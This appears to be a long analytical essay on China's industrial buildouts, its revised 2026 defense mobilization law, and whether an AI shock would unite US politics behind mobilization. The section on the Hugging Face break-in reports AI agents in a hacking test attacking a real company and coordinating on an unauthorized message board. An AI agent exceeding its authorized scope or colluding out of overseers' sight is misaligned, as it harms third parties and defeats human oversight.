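In 2009 China began subsidizing electric vehicles in selected cities, mainly for public fleets. A 2012 plan called for cumulative output of 5 million electric and plug-in hybrid vehicles by 2020. Sales were only about 13,000 in 2012 and did not pass 300,000 a year until 2015. Some of the early growth was fraudulent, because companies claimed subsidies for vehicles they had never finished.

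From 2015 the government kept a list of approved battery makers and tied vehicle subsidies to it. The list excluded the South Korean companies LG and Samsung, so Chinese producers had a protected market until 2019. CATL, a private company founded in 2011, became the world's largest maker of electric vehicle batteries in 2017.

As with solar power, the battery industry grew fastest once it was already large. Batteries installed in new vehicles in China rose from 64 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2020 to 388 GWh in 2023 and about 770 GWh in 2025. National purchase subsidies ended in 2022, although buyers kept a tax exemption. By then, lower prices and better cars had created demand that no longer depended on those subsidies. The price war later spread to cars, and carmakers also became a target of the campaign against involution.

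### Shipbuilding

In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji said China hoped to become the largest shipbuilding country by 2015. In 2006 the government set targets of 15 million deadweight tons (the load ships can carry) a year by 2010 and 22 million by 2015. The 2010 target was modest, since the figure for 2005 was already about 12 million tons, according to Marine Link's *China's Shipbuilding Capacities Reached 12 Million DWT* (2006). Shipyards passed the 2010 target in 2007 and the 2015 target in 2008. Seatrade Maritime News (2011) reports that they completed 65.6 million tons in 2010.

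Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimated what this growth cost. Chinese governments did not publish their subsidies, so the economists modeled how shipyards decide to open, invest, produce and close, and fitted the model to data on yards in China, Japan and South Korea. When Chinese yards behaved as if their costs had fallen after a policy began, the economists counted the part of the fall that market conditions could not explain as a subsidy.

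By this method, subsidies from 2006 to 2013 came to 624 billion yuan, or $91 billion. About 69% of the money helped new yards open, mainly through cheap land and easier licensing. Another 25% lowered production costs, and the last 6% supported investment.

The subsidies raised investment by 140%, the entry of new yards by 120% and China's share of the world market by more than 40%. About 70% of the expansion was business taken from Japanese and South Korean yards. Chinese shipbuilders gained only 18 yuan in lifetime profits for every 100 yuan of subsidy, but subsidies for production and investment brought in 153 yuan of revenue for every 100 spent. Subsidies for new yards failed even on revenue, because they attracted small, inefficient companies.

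The shipbuilding expansion may have had wider benefits. Barwick and colleagues calculate that a larger world fleet cut freight rates by 6% and raised China's trade by $144 billion a year, although extra trade is not the same as extra income. But an earlier study by Kalouptsidi implied minimal benefits for shipping, according to Microeconomic Insights' *China's hidden shipbuilding subsidies and their impact on its industrial dominance*.

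During the boom, more than 30 new shipyards a year opened in China, compared with one or two each in Japan and South Korea. Ship prices collapsed after 2008, and in 2009 the government stopped accepting applications for new yards. Output kept rising as yards worked through old orders. It peaked at about 77 million tons in 2011, then fell to about 45 million in 2013. In 2014 the government published a "White List" of 60 yards that would get priority for support. By 2016 the listed yards made about 90% of deliveries, according to CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security. Barwick and colleagues find that the list favored state-owned companies over the most efficient ones.

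The industry has since recovered. China Daily (2026) reports 2025 output of 53.7 million tons, or 56% of the world total. Global Times' *China takes 81.8% of global new ship orders in first nine months* (2026) reports that yards completed 58.1 million tons in the first nine months of 2026, 51% more than a year earlier, and took 82% of new orders worldwide. At that rate of completion, output in 2026 would only match the record set in 2011. Tonnage does not necessarily reflect a ship's value or complexity, according to RTP's *China concentra mais de 80% das novas encomendas mundiais de navios* (2026).

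### Growth compared

The annual figures below come from Chinese ministries and industry associations. The 2026 solar figure covers ten months and comes from pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). The shipbuilding figure covers nine months.

| Year | High-speed line opened, km | Solar installed, GW | Vehicle batteries installed, GWh | Ships completed, million tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
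| 2010 | 2,400 | 0.5 | – | 66 |
| 2015 | 3,400 | 15 | 16 | 42 |
| 2020 | 2,500 | 48 | 64 | 39 |
| 2022 | 2,100 | 87 | 295 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,800 | 217 | 388 | 42 |
| 2024 | 2,500 | 277 | 548 | 48 |
| 2025 | 2,900 | 315 | 770 | 54 |
| 2026, part of year | – | 124 | – | 58 |

The next table gives the lag from the main policy decision to the first large output, and the fastest average growth over three years. It leaves out solar's first jump, from 2010 to 2013, when installations grew almost 3x a year from a tiny base.

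| Industry | Decision | First large output | Lag | Fastest three-year growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail | Network plan, 2004 | 2,000 km opened in 2009 | 5 years | 1.5x a year, 2011 to 2014, rebounding after the crash |
| Solar power | National feed-in tariff, 2011 | 11 GW in 2013 | 2 years | 1.7x a year, 2021 to 2024 |
| Vehicle batteries | First vehicle subsidies, 2009 | 16 GWh in 2015 | 6 years | 1.8x a year, 2020 to 2023 |
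| Shipbuilding | First national plan, 2003 | 19 million tons in 2007 | 4 years | 1.5x a year, 2007 to 2010 |

Growth of 1.5x to 1.8x a year means output doubles every 14 to 21 months. That is slower than the growth in American combat munitions output, which averaged 2.3x a year from 1940 to 1944, and not far below that of the zone economy in *AI 2027*, which doubles every year. But each of these Chinese industries could draw steel, workers and electricity from a much larger economy, whereas the zones in the scenario eventually have to expand everything together.

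Few industries keep up such rates for long. *China's Industrial Policy*, a 2019 presentation by Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, shows Chinese output of cars, car parts, steel and solar equipment growing 20 to 30 times in 15 years. That is about 1.2x a year, or a doubling every three to three and a half years.

### Targets, land and competition

All these buildouts began with a signal from Beijing. National plans showed provincial leaders and bankers which industries the central government would support, but rarely specified which company should build what. Twelve provinces designated shipbuilding a pillar or strategic industry in their plans for 2006 to 2010, and 16 did so in the next round of plans.

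Provinces then supplied land and credit. Jiangsu, near Shanghai, set up banks to finance shipyards and attracted 40% of the industry's investment from 2006 to 2011. In rail, a company owned by the central and provincial governments usually built each line and borrowed about half the cost. The governments provided the rest, and the province could contribute much of its share as land. Local leaders competed with one another for the growth, jobs and tax revenue.

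In most of these industries, this left China with far more companies than it needed. Barwick and colleagues count 266 Chinese shipyards in their data, compared with 108 in Japan and 46 in South Korea. Suppliers set up near their customers, so a battery maker could buy chemicals, films and machinery within a short drive and have a faulty part replaced quickly. Competition drove prices down. State banks and local governments often kept weak companies open when private lenders would have given up on them, and those companies' factories added to the surplus.

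In rail, by contrast, the state planned, built and ran the network, and rail operators hardly competed for passengers. Standard designs helped keep construction costs at about two-thirds of those in other countries, according to a World Bank finding reported by China's State Council. But until 2013 the same ministry built the lines and regulated their safety, which made it easier to approve the faulty signals at Wenzhou.

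In solar and batteries, the state mostly created demand and supplied cheap inputs, while private companies improved the products and cut costs. In shipbuilding, state-owned firms accounted for 38% of investment from 2006 to 2011, joint ventures for 36% and private firms for 25%. State direction therefore seems to explain why so much capacity appeared at once, and competition explains more of the fall in panel and battery prices. Only shipbuilding has a careful estimate of how much of the buildout would have happened without the subsidies.

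### Advanced chips

China has given advanced chips at least as much priority as ships, with slower results. The central government set up chip investment funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Before adjusting for inflation, their combined size is similar to the estimated shipbuilding subsidies, and provinces spent additional money on chips. A 2015 roadmap called for domestic producers to meet 70% of the country's chip demand by 2025, but outside estimates put the actual share well below half.

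Local competition sometimes made things worse. A district government in Wuhan backed a chip plant with a planned cost of 128 billion yuan, although its founders had little experience in the industry. The project ran out of money in 2020 and closed without making a chip.

China's main obstacle in chipmaking is lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to go from an early prototype to mass production. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, and the United States has restricted exports of other advanced chipmaking tools since 2022. Chinese engineers learned from trains they bought abroad, but these controls kept them from doing the same with the best chipmaking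 equipment.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In 2026 China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, still depended on older machines, many of them Dutch, for its most advanced chips. It can make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times, but this costs more and produces more defective chips.

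China has had little trouble expanding production of simpler chips quickly, because it could buy the machines it needed. It bought nearly $50 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than any other country, and the number of chips it made rose by 22%. An AGI mobilization that depended on advanced Chinese chips would still be limited by lithography, even if every province gave it land and credit.

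### What idle capacity could do

China has sometimes raised output within months, mostly by using factories and skills it already had. In February 2020, as Covid spread, daily mask production rose about twelvefold. BYD, a maker of cars and batteries, converted part of its operations and was making 5 million masks a day by mid-March. Masks are simple to make, but American manufacturers moved at a similar speed when they had a proven product and a building to make it in.

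Shipyards show how quickly capacity can return after years of disuse. According to Lloyd's List's *China consolidates shipbuilding supremacy as global fleet renewal gathers pace*, Chinese yards increased production by reopening idle facilities and expanding working ones, while South Korean and Japanese yards lacked workers and space. The speed depended on the condition of the yard:

| Project | Work | Time |
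|---|---|---|
| Wison, Nantong | Longer dock, new crane and workshops at a working yard | About 8 months |
| Hengli, Dalian | Purchase of a yard idle for nearly a decade, to first delivery | 21 months |
| Yangzijiang, new base | New docks and facilities, from investment plan to planned opening | About 2 years |

iMarine's *Several Chinese shipbuilders restarted and expanded as the boom returns* is the source for the first two intervals and the investment plan for the third. Even the yard that had stood idle for years delivered within two years, while most of these industries took four to six years to build up.

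By late 2026, the shipyards had used up much of this slack. Their order book of 399 million tons would keep them busy for about five years at the current rate. One Shanghai yard's slots for gas carriers extend to 2031, according to PortNews' *China takes 81.8% of global new ship orders as output jumps 50.7%* (2026). In an emergency, the state could push commercial orders aside. Funaiole told Congress in July 2026, in testimony titled *Charting a New Course*, that China could use its commercial yards to repair warships and to build or convert transport vessels. He added that warships differ substantially from merchant ships, so a yard that builds tankers could not simply switch to destroyers.

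Solar factories have more spare capacity, enough to make about 70% more panels than in 2024 without any new buildings if every plant could run at full capacity. Using those panels to power data centers would take longer, because the panels also need land, power lines and storage. China's large power plants already ran 312 fewer hours in 2025 than the year before, as pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026) reports, partly because the grid could not always use wind and solar power when it was available.

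China's most useful spare capacity for making robots is probably in its car industry. China made about 31 million vehicles in 2024 using about 72% of its capacity, according to official statistics. The unused 28% could in theory make another million vehicles a month. At *AI 2027*'s ratio of one robot per car, that would be enough to make the scenario's million robots a month without cutting car production.

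That figure is an upper limit. Much of the idle capacity is in plants built for gasoline models that no longer sell, and some of those plants have lost their workers. Robots also need motors, gears and sensors in quantities that nobody yet makes. With the surplus, China could skip much of the construction, but it would still have to develop a reliable robot and expand the parts industry. The lags for that are closer to those for batteries than to those for masks.

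The reserve may also shrink. The campaign against price wars aims to close surplus factories, and companies that have lost money for years have little reason to maintain empty ones. If the campaign succeeds, Chinese manufacturers will be more profitable but will have less idle capacity for an emergency.

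## China's defense mobilization law and the bodies that would carry it out

The National Defense Mobilization Law would give the Chinese state the legal authority to take over idle car plants, redirect shipyards and seize civilian equipment. It was the first law of its kind in the People's Republic. Lee and Kim (2023), in *China's National Defense Mobilization Law*, report that China set up a mobilization commission in 1994 and that the legislature began planning a law in 1998. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions, passed the law in February 2010.

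The Standing Committee adopted a thorough revision of the law on August 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 1. China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026) reports that the revised law has 82 articles, ten more than the 2010 version. The Standing Committee has never ordered a national mobilization under either version, so nobody knows how the strongest powers would work in practice.

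### From a threat to an order

Under the 2010 law, the Standing Committee could order mobilization when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security was threatened. The revision adds "development interests" to these grounds. The official text, in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), also defines mobilization for the first time. In the English version in CPPR's *China National Defense Mobilization law*, mobilization serves to "convert economic and social strength into national defence capabilities".

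China's National Defense Law already listed development interests as a reason to mobilize (China Daily, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense*, 2020). The wider grounds are therefore less new than the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) suggests in calling them the key change.

Under the formal procedure, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, propose a general or partial mobilization. The Standing Committee decides, the president proclaims the order, and the two proposing bodies carry it out. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, they can start before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they do so.

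The legal steps could probably be finished within days of Xi Jinping deciding to mobilize. Xi is president, head of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* describes the congress as a rubber stamp for the party's priorities.

### What an order allows

Most of the law's compulsory powers take effect only with a mobilization order. Before that, companies and citizens have to prepare by answering surveys, keeping reserves and training. The Pentagon, by contrast, uses the Defense Production Act routinely in peacetime.

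The table below draws on the official text and two other sources. The compensation terms and labor service details come from the April draft, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026). The entries on taking property and controlling whole sectors come from a Taiwanese news site's summary of the adopted law, 聯合新聞網's *中國修訂國防動員法 經濟科技領域也納入動員範圍*.

| Power | After a mobilization order | Limits and compensation |
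|---|---|---|
| Directed production | Companies with assigned tasks must convert or expand production, and their suppliers must serve them first | Military goods only; the state compensates direct losses |
| Taking of property | Governments from the county level up can take facilities, equipment, premises and materials if reserves cannot meet needs in time | Homes and household necessities are exempt; the state returns property after use or pays "fair and reasonable" compensation |
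| Defense service | Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 must serve if called | Exemptions include pregnant women and staff in compulsory education; employees keep their pay |
| Reserves | The State Council and Central Military Commission, or bodies they authorize, release strategic materials | Ordinary rules apply to other stocks |
| Sector controls | The state can control finance, transport, telecommunications, energy, food, trade and other sectors | Only in the area under mobilization, and only while necessary |

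The production power resembles an American priority rating but is broader. Suppliers must give mobilized producers priority for technology, data and software as well as for energy and materials. A company that refuses an assigned task would first get an order to comply. Under the draft, the government could then force it to comply and fine it.

The draft defines defense service narrowly, as supporting military operations, dealing with war damage and helping to keep public order. A government that needed 100,000 people to build robot factories might not be able to conscript them under this definition. It might instead use another clause, which allows "special work systems" in companies, but the draft does not explain what those are.

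The Standing Committee also added expropriation, in which the state takes ownership of property, to the final law. The April draft had allowed only requisition, in which the state uses property and returns it. Taiwanese investors asked whether they could lose their factories on the mainland. According to HK01's *新《國防動員法》可徵收台企資產*, a Beijing spokesperson replied that the law set clear conditions and procedures, but she did not say whether the power covered Taiwanese companies' assets and technology, or how compensation would work.

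A data center is plainly a facility, so a county or city government could take one over after an order. American presidents have had no comparable power under the Defense Production Act since 1953.

### The commission, the department and the local offices

The National Defense Mobilization Commission brings together civilian ministries and the military. It drafts the national mobilization plan, while its member ministries plan for their own industries and provincial commissions plan for their territory. Under the 2010 law, the State Council and the Central Military Commission jointly led mobilization. The revision places the mobilization commission under the "centralized and unified leadership" of the party's Central Committee.

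The commission's task is to "organize, guide and coordinate", and it relies on ministries to carry out its decisions. Several of Roosevelt's early agencies had the same weakness. The Chinese commission would need the kind of support from Xi that Roosevelt gave Byrnes, and whether it would get that support has not yet been tested in a large industrial emergency.

The military reforms of 2016 created a National Defense Mobilization Department within the Central Military Commission. It oversees most of the provincial military districts, which manage militia and reserves and deal with local governments. Officers can tell civilian officials what the armed forces need, but civilian departments have most of the contact with factories.

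The party decided to reorganize the system in 2019. A decision by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2021) adjusted how parts of the mobilization law applied during the reform. Provinces, cities and counties began opening mobilization offices in late 2022. The revised law followed in 2026 and mostly confirmed an organization that already existed.

Many of the new offices grew out of civil air defense offices, according to *中国《国防动员法》大修 理顺军地权责强化平战转换* (2026), a report in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. In the report, the Taiwanese defense researcher Shen Ming-shih says the 2015 military reforms had left gaps between military and local responsibilities, and he expects the local offices to clarify the chain of command. But civil air defense officials mainly know about shelters and sirens, so they have little preparation for converting a car plant to military production.

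Shanghai's office is trying to acquire other skills. The civil defense newsletter *上海民防之声* (上海市民防宣传教育中心, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the office's leaders held a study session on using digital technology in mobilization work, with a lecture by the head of the city's data bureau.

### Surveys, ships and exercises

China surveys its "mobilization potential", which covers people, equipment, materials and industrial capacity, so that officials know what a factory can make before they assign it work. The revised law makes these surveys part of the government's regular statistics and requires continual updating. Companies must answer truthfully. After a mobilization order, the local offices can collect data directly if the statistical agencies can't get it.

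American planners made similar surveys before the Second World War, but knowing what each plant can make doesn't show whether all the plants will have enough copper. To help address this problem, the Chinese law newly requires officials to assess the security of military supply chains.

The quality of the surveys is hard to judge from outside, but the revision of the law suggests some dissatisfaction. In *专家解读新修订的国防动员法* (佟, 2026), an interview on the Chinese military's news site, the law professor Li Weihai says responsibility for drawing up plans had been unclear. He adds that the new system of targets and evaluations is meant to put firm pressure on officials to prepare. The April draft also had penalties for companies that submit false data and for officials who falsify it.

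Beijing also tries to build military uses into civilian products from the start. The State Council and the Central Military Commission approve a catalog of construction projects and important products that must meet defense requirements. Civilian departments consult the military when companies design these projects and products. Technical standards issued in 2015 cover five types of ship, including container ships and roll-on/roll-off vessels, which carry vehicles. A ferry with a stronger deck and ramp, for example, can carry tanks as well as trucks.

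The armed forces have practiced with such ferries for years, and some ferries have launched amphibious vehicles at sea. Outside analysts generally found these exercises small compared with what an invasion of Taiwan would require. The exercises also test transport, not production. The revised law requires companies with wartime production tasks to hold regular drills, but a drill in which managers go through a plan shows much less about a company's ability to produce than retooling a line and delivering a thousand machines would.

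Corruption is another reason for doubt. The party expelled a former defense minister, Li Shangfu, in 2024 and accused him of damaging the military's equipment sector. The analyst Samantha Hoffman writes in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that it is uncertain whether China could keep supplying people, materials, money and technology in a long war without serious economic and social trouble.

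### The Third Front

China has redirected much of its industry under threat before, without a mobilization law or a general war. In 1964 Mao Zedong ordered the construction of a second industrial base deep in the interior, which planners called the Third Front, because most Chinese industry was on the coast and in the northeast, where it was exposed to attack. He feared an attack by the United States, which was escalating its war in Vietnam, and later by the Soviet Union.

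The Third Front was a huge program for a poor country. According to official figures, the state spent about 205 billion yuan on it by 1980, nearly two-fifths of national construction investment, and built some 1,100 large and medium-sized projects. In the late 1960s, the interior received about half of national construction investment. Around four million people moved there or worked on the projects, many with little choice.

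Some construction started within months, but large output took years:

| Project | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chengdu–Kunming railway | Work resumed in 1964 | Opened in July 1970 | About 6 years |
| Panzhihua steelworks, Sichuan | 1965 | First iron in July 1970 | About 5 years |
| Second Automobile Works, Hubei | 1967 | First truck model in regular production in 1975 | About 8 years |

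The railway needed hundreds of tunnels through the mountains, and more than 2,000 workers died building it. Mao's own Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, disrupted work at all three projects, so the usual difficulty of building in a remote place doesn't explain all of the delays.

The choice of sites did lasting damage. Officials were told to build near mountains, spread plants out and hide them, in caves if necessary. A factory might have its workshops in several valleys, with trucks carrying parts between them. In a 1980s government review of nearly 2,000 Third Front enterprises and institutes, 48% counted as successes and 45% as basically sound but unable to use their full capacity. The remaining 7% had hopeless sites or no clear product. The economist Barry Naughton estimated in 1988 that Chinese industrial output was 10 to 15% lower than it would have been without the program.

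Mao wanted to protect industry from bombing, so speed and cost were not his only aims. Panzhihua and the truck works also became important companies. The Third Front is the clearest Chinese case of leaders reorganizing industry because they feared a rival. They decided quickly, hardly anyone could object, and a mistake about location lasted for decades. Beijing would face a similar choice in an AI buildout if it wanted its data centers and robot plants to survive an attack, because dispersed or hidden sites would be slower to build and supply.

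### Covid without a mobilization order

China's response to Covid in early 2020 resembled a national mobilization, but the government relied on public health and emergency laws. Officials closed off Wuhan on January 23. State construction companies built a 1,000-bed hospital from prefabricated units in about ten days, and more than 42,000 medical workers came to Hubei from elsewhere. The government promised to buy surplus protective equipment, so manufacturers could expand without worrying that demand would fall after the outbreak.

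China's COVID-19 response showed how quickly the state can move people and existing supplies. But most of the goods, such as masks, were simple, and more difficult technology took longer. Chinese companies quickly produced conventional vaccines in huge quantities, but regulators did not approve the first Chinese mRNA vaccine until March 2023, more than two years after Western regulators first authorized mRNA vaccines.

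Local governments' power to requisition goods also caused conflict between them. In February 2020 the city of Dali in Yunnan requisitioned masks on their way to Chongqing, which also needed them. Higher authorities made Dali return what it could and disciplined the officials responsible. After a mobilization order, thousands of county governments would have the power to take property, and the central government would have to stop them from taking one another's supplies.

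Strict control could reduce output. In 2022, the Shanghai lockdown stopped production at Tesla's plant for about three weeks. China's pandemic response is good evidence that Beijing can impose priorities nationwide, but weaker evidence of how fast it could build a complex new industry.

### An AI race without a war

China's leaders can invoke the law without a war. They could describe an American lead in AGI as a threat to security or development interests, and no independent court would be likely to overrule them. SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test* reports that an official explaining the original law in 2010 already spoke of "traditional and non-traditional threats".

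In an AI mobilization, the state could use these powers to take over data centers, give them priority for electricity and control the movement of money. But the clause on directed production covers goods for military use. That would include robots for the army and the specialized machines for making them. Robots that mostly build civilian factories, as in the zones of *AI 2027*, would qualify only if the clause were read broadly.

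The revised law gives AI a larger place than the original did. One new article commits the state to developing mobilization forces in "emerging fields", and another commits it to collecting data for mobilization. Li Weihai, the law professor in Tong's interview, interprets the changes as extending mobilization to the allocation of computing power, although neither article mentions it. Hoffman goes further, arguing that the legal system treats a model such as Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, as an asset the state can mobilize. That is a reasonable account of the direction of policy, but the specific duties to stockpile software and data fall on organizations with mobilization tasks, and companies rarely disclose whether they have such tasks.

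Most of the reported concern about the revision relates to Taiwan. Taipei Times' *China revises mobilization law for 'national unification'* (2026) quotes an official who links it to Xi's "historic mission of national unification". Because of this link, a mobilization order issued over AI would be dangerous. The president has to proclaim it, and Washington and Taipei could easily mistake it for preparation for war. Foreign companies would start moving money and staff out of China.

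Beijing can also direct industry without a mobilization order or an emergency. The state owns the largest banks, the party appoints the heads of major state companies, and private firms depend on officials for land, licenses and credit. The current five-year plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, NPC Observer, 2026) has a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. China used similar tools to build its solar, battery and shipbuilding industries. In September 2025 the internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

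A formal order would add the most if cooperation failed, for instance if private suppliers refused to break profitable contracts, provinces hoarded parts or owners tried to move assets abroad. It would not relieve the shortage of advanced lithography machines. In an AI race short of war, the leadership would therefore probably begin with party instructions, bank loans and revised plans, and keep the mobilization law in reserve. Outsiders might see no clear decision date, and anyone who dated the start of mobilization from a presidential order could miss a year or more of preparation.

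## Whether an AI shock would produce political agreement to mobilize

If Beijing began to mobilize with party instructions and bank loans, outsiders might not notice for months. Washington could not act so quietly, because Congress has to vote the money and states and counties have to approve most of the sites. An American mobilization needs agreement among people who usually disagree, and the AGI scenarios assume that a shock would produce it. The argument has four premises:

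1. Something happens that voters and politicians cannot miss, such as an announcement of AGI or a serious AI attack.
2. They see it mainly as a threat from a foreign rival.
3. Most people in both parties see it that way.
4. They agree that the answer is to build computers, power plants and factories faster.

Any of these four steps can fail even if the earlier ones hold. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, all four would hold about 24% of the time.

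### Agreement before Pearl Harbor

Pearl Harbor is the usual example of a shock that unites a country. The next day the Senate voted for war 82 to 0 and the House 388 to 1. But the United States had by then been rearming for 19 months, and it had begun with little agreement about the war. The polling company Gallup asked about it repeatedly:

| Date | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
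| September 1939 | Sending American forces to fight Germany | More than 80% against |
| June 1940 | Risking war to help Britain | 35% in favor |
| September 1940 | Risking war to help Britain | 52% in favor |
| April 1941 | War, if nothing else would defeat Germany and its allies | 68% in favor |
| April 1941 | Going to war now, if there were a referendum | About 80% against |
| December 1941 | The declaration of war on Japan | 97% in favor |

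The figures are rough, because Gallup's samples at the time included too few women, Black Americans and poor people. The answers also depended heavily on the question. In April 1941, most people would accept war as a last resort, but few wanted to enter it that month.

Americans agreed to build weapons much sooner than they agreed to use them. In June 1940, as France fell, the House voted 316 to 0 for a huge expansion of the Navy after less than an hour of debate. Support for a draft rose from about half of the public in early June to around 70% in late August, and Congress passed the country's first peacetime draft in September.

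Measures that seemed to bring war closer were more divisive. The House passed Lend-Lease in February 1941 by 260 votes to 165, with most Republicans against it. In August it voted 203 to 202 to keep draftees in the Army beyond their first year. If one supporter had switched sides, the Army would have had to start sending trained men home that fall, a few months before Pearl Harbor.

A president does not need a united country to begin a mobilization. Roosevelt needed Congress to fund ships, aircraft and factories, and Congress did so while the public still opposed entering the war. Arms contracts were also easy to support in 1940, when about eight million people were out of work. Voters would be less willing to support an AI buildout if they expected it to take their jobs.

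### Sputnik and Covid

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Radio amateurs could hear its signal, and it was clear who had built it. Democrats accused President Dwight Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind, and Senator Lyndon Johnson opened hearings in November. Eisenhower thought the alarm was exaggerated, partly because of what secret reconnaissance flights over the Soviet Union had shown him.

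Eisenhower still signed the law creating NASA in July 1958 and the National Defense Education Act in September. The education act provided about $1 billion over four years, mainly for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. Both laws had bipartisan support and were enacted ten to eleven months after Sputnik. NASA could open that October because it took over an existing research agency with about 8,000 employees.

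Sputnik is the best precedent for a clear foreign lead without an attack, and the U.S. response was much smaller than a wartime mobilization. Defense spending stayed near 10% of national output and then slipped. Large sums for space came only after a Soviet cosmonaut orbited the Earth in April 1961 and President John F. Kennedy called for a moon landing the next month. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, nine years after Sputnik, at more than 4% of federal spending.

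Covid produced faster agreement, but it did not last. Two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency in March 2020, he signed a relief law of about $2 trillion that the Senate had passed 96 to 0. Even then, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the danger. That month the Pew Research Center found 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans considered the virus a major threat to public health. By July the figures were 85% and 46%, and the parties were fighting over masks and closures.

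In the summer of 2020, about three-quarters of Americans, including large majorities in both parties, had an unfavorable opinion of China, but they still disagreed about how to respond to the pandemic at home. Congress had agreed to send people money, which required little of them. An AI mobilization would require some communities to accept power plants and data centers, so it could meet the kind of resistance that pandemic closures did.

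### Calls for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, listed as its first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI-related goods a DX rating, the top priority grade. Congress has not set up such a program.

Two months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to train. The release was a shock somewhat like Sputnik, though smaller. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry.

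People drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's model about American limits on chip exports. Some thought it proved the limits had failed. Others pointed out that DeepSeek's founder had called the shortage of advanced chips his main problem. Members of both parties proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices, and companies kept spending heavily on data centers, but nobody in power used the shock to take control of industry. The model was slightly worse and much cheaper, which is a less obvious sign of a foreign lead than a satellite in orbit.

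Trump's November 2025 executive order launching the Genesis Mission describes its urgency and ambition as comparable to the Manhattan Project's. It directs the Energy Department to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, and to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem within 270 days. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and built whole towns and factories, while the Genesis Mission relies mostly on existing laboratories. The order does not provide new money or require private companies to make anything.

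### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 the country had an AI shock that no politician could miss. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and had coordinated on a message board OpenAI had not authorized.

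The attackers belonged to an American company, so no foreign government was to blame. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and paused more in September after another incident. Employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for deliberate pacing of the technology, and several chief executives also asked for a slower pace. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry, although Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

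Congress had several AI proposals but little time to act on them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, lists Kennedy's bill, a proposal by Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and a safety bill from Hawley, none with a date for a vote. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed their leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The parties did cooperate, but on restraining AI companies rather than mobilizing industry.

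Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought it would help China. On September 29 he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord. The accord is voluntary and mostly covers measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Five days later he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI.

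The task force has 120 days to report. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Clayton has compared the government's role to a "cop on the beat" and wants a system for reporting incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. He also talks about staying ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but none of the committees listed in Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* is about building factories or power plants. They deal with incident response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability.

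In September the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the November talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good practice in testing models. Afterward he said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this.

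In the months after the most alarming AI incident so far, Washington opened a line of communication with its main rival and did not order a buildout against it. This does not amount to a truce. Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. At the same summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Yonhap's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

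### Polls, data centers and the midterms

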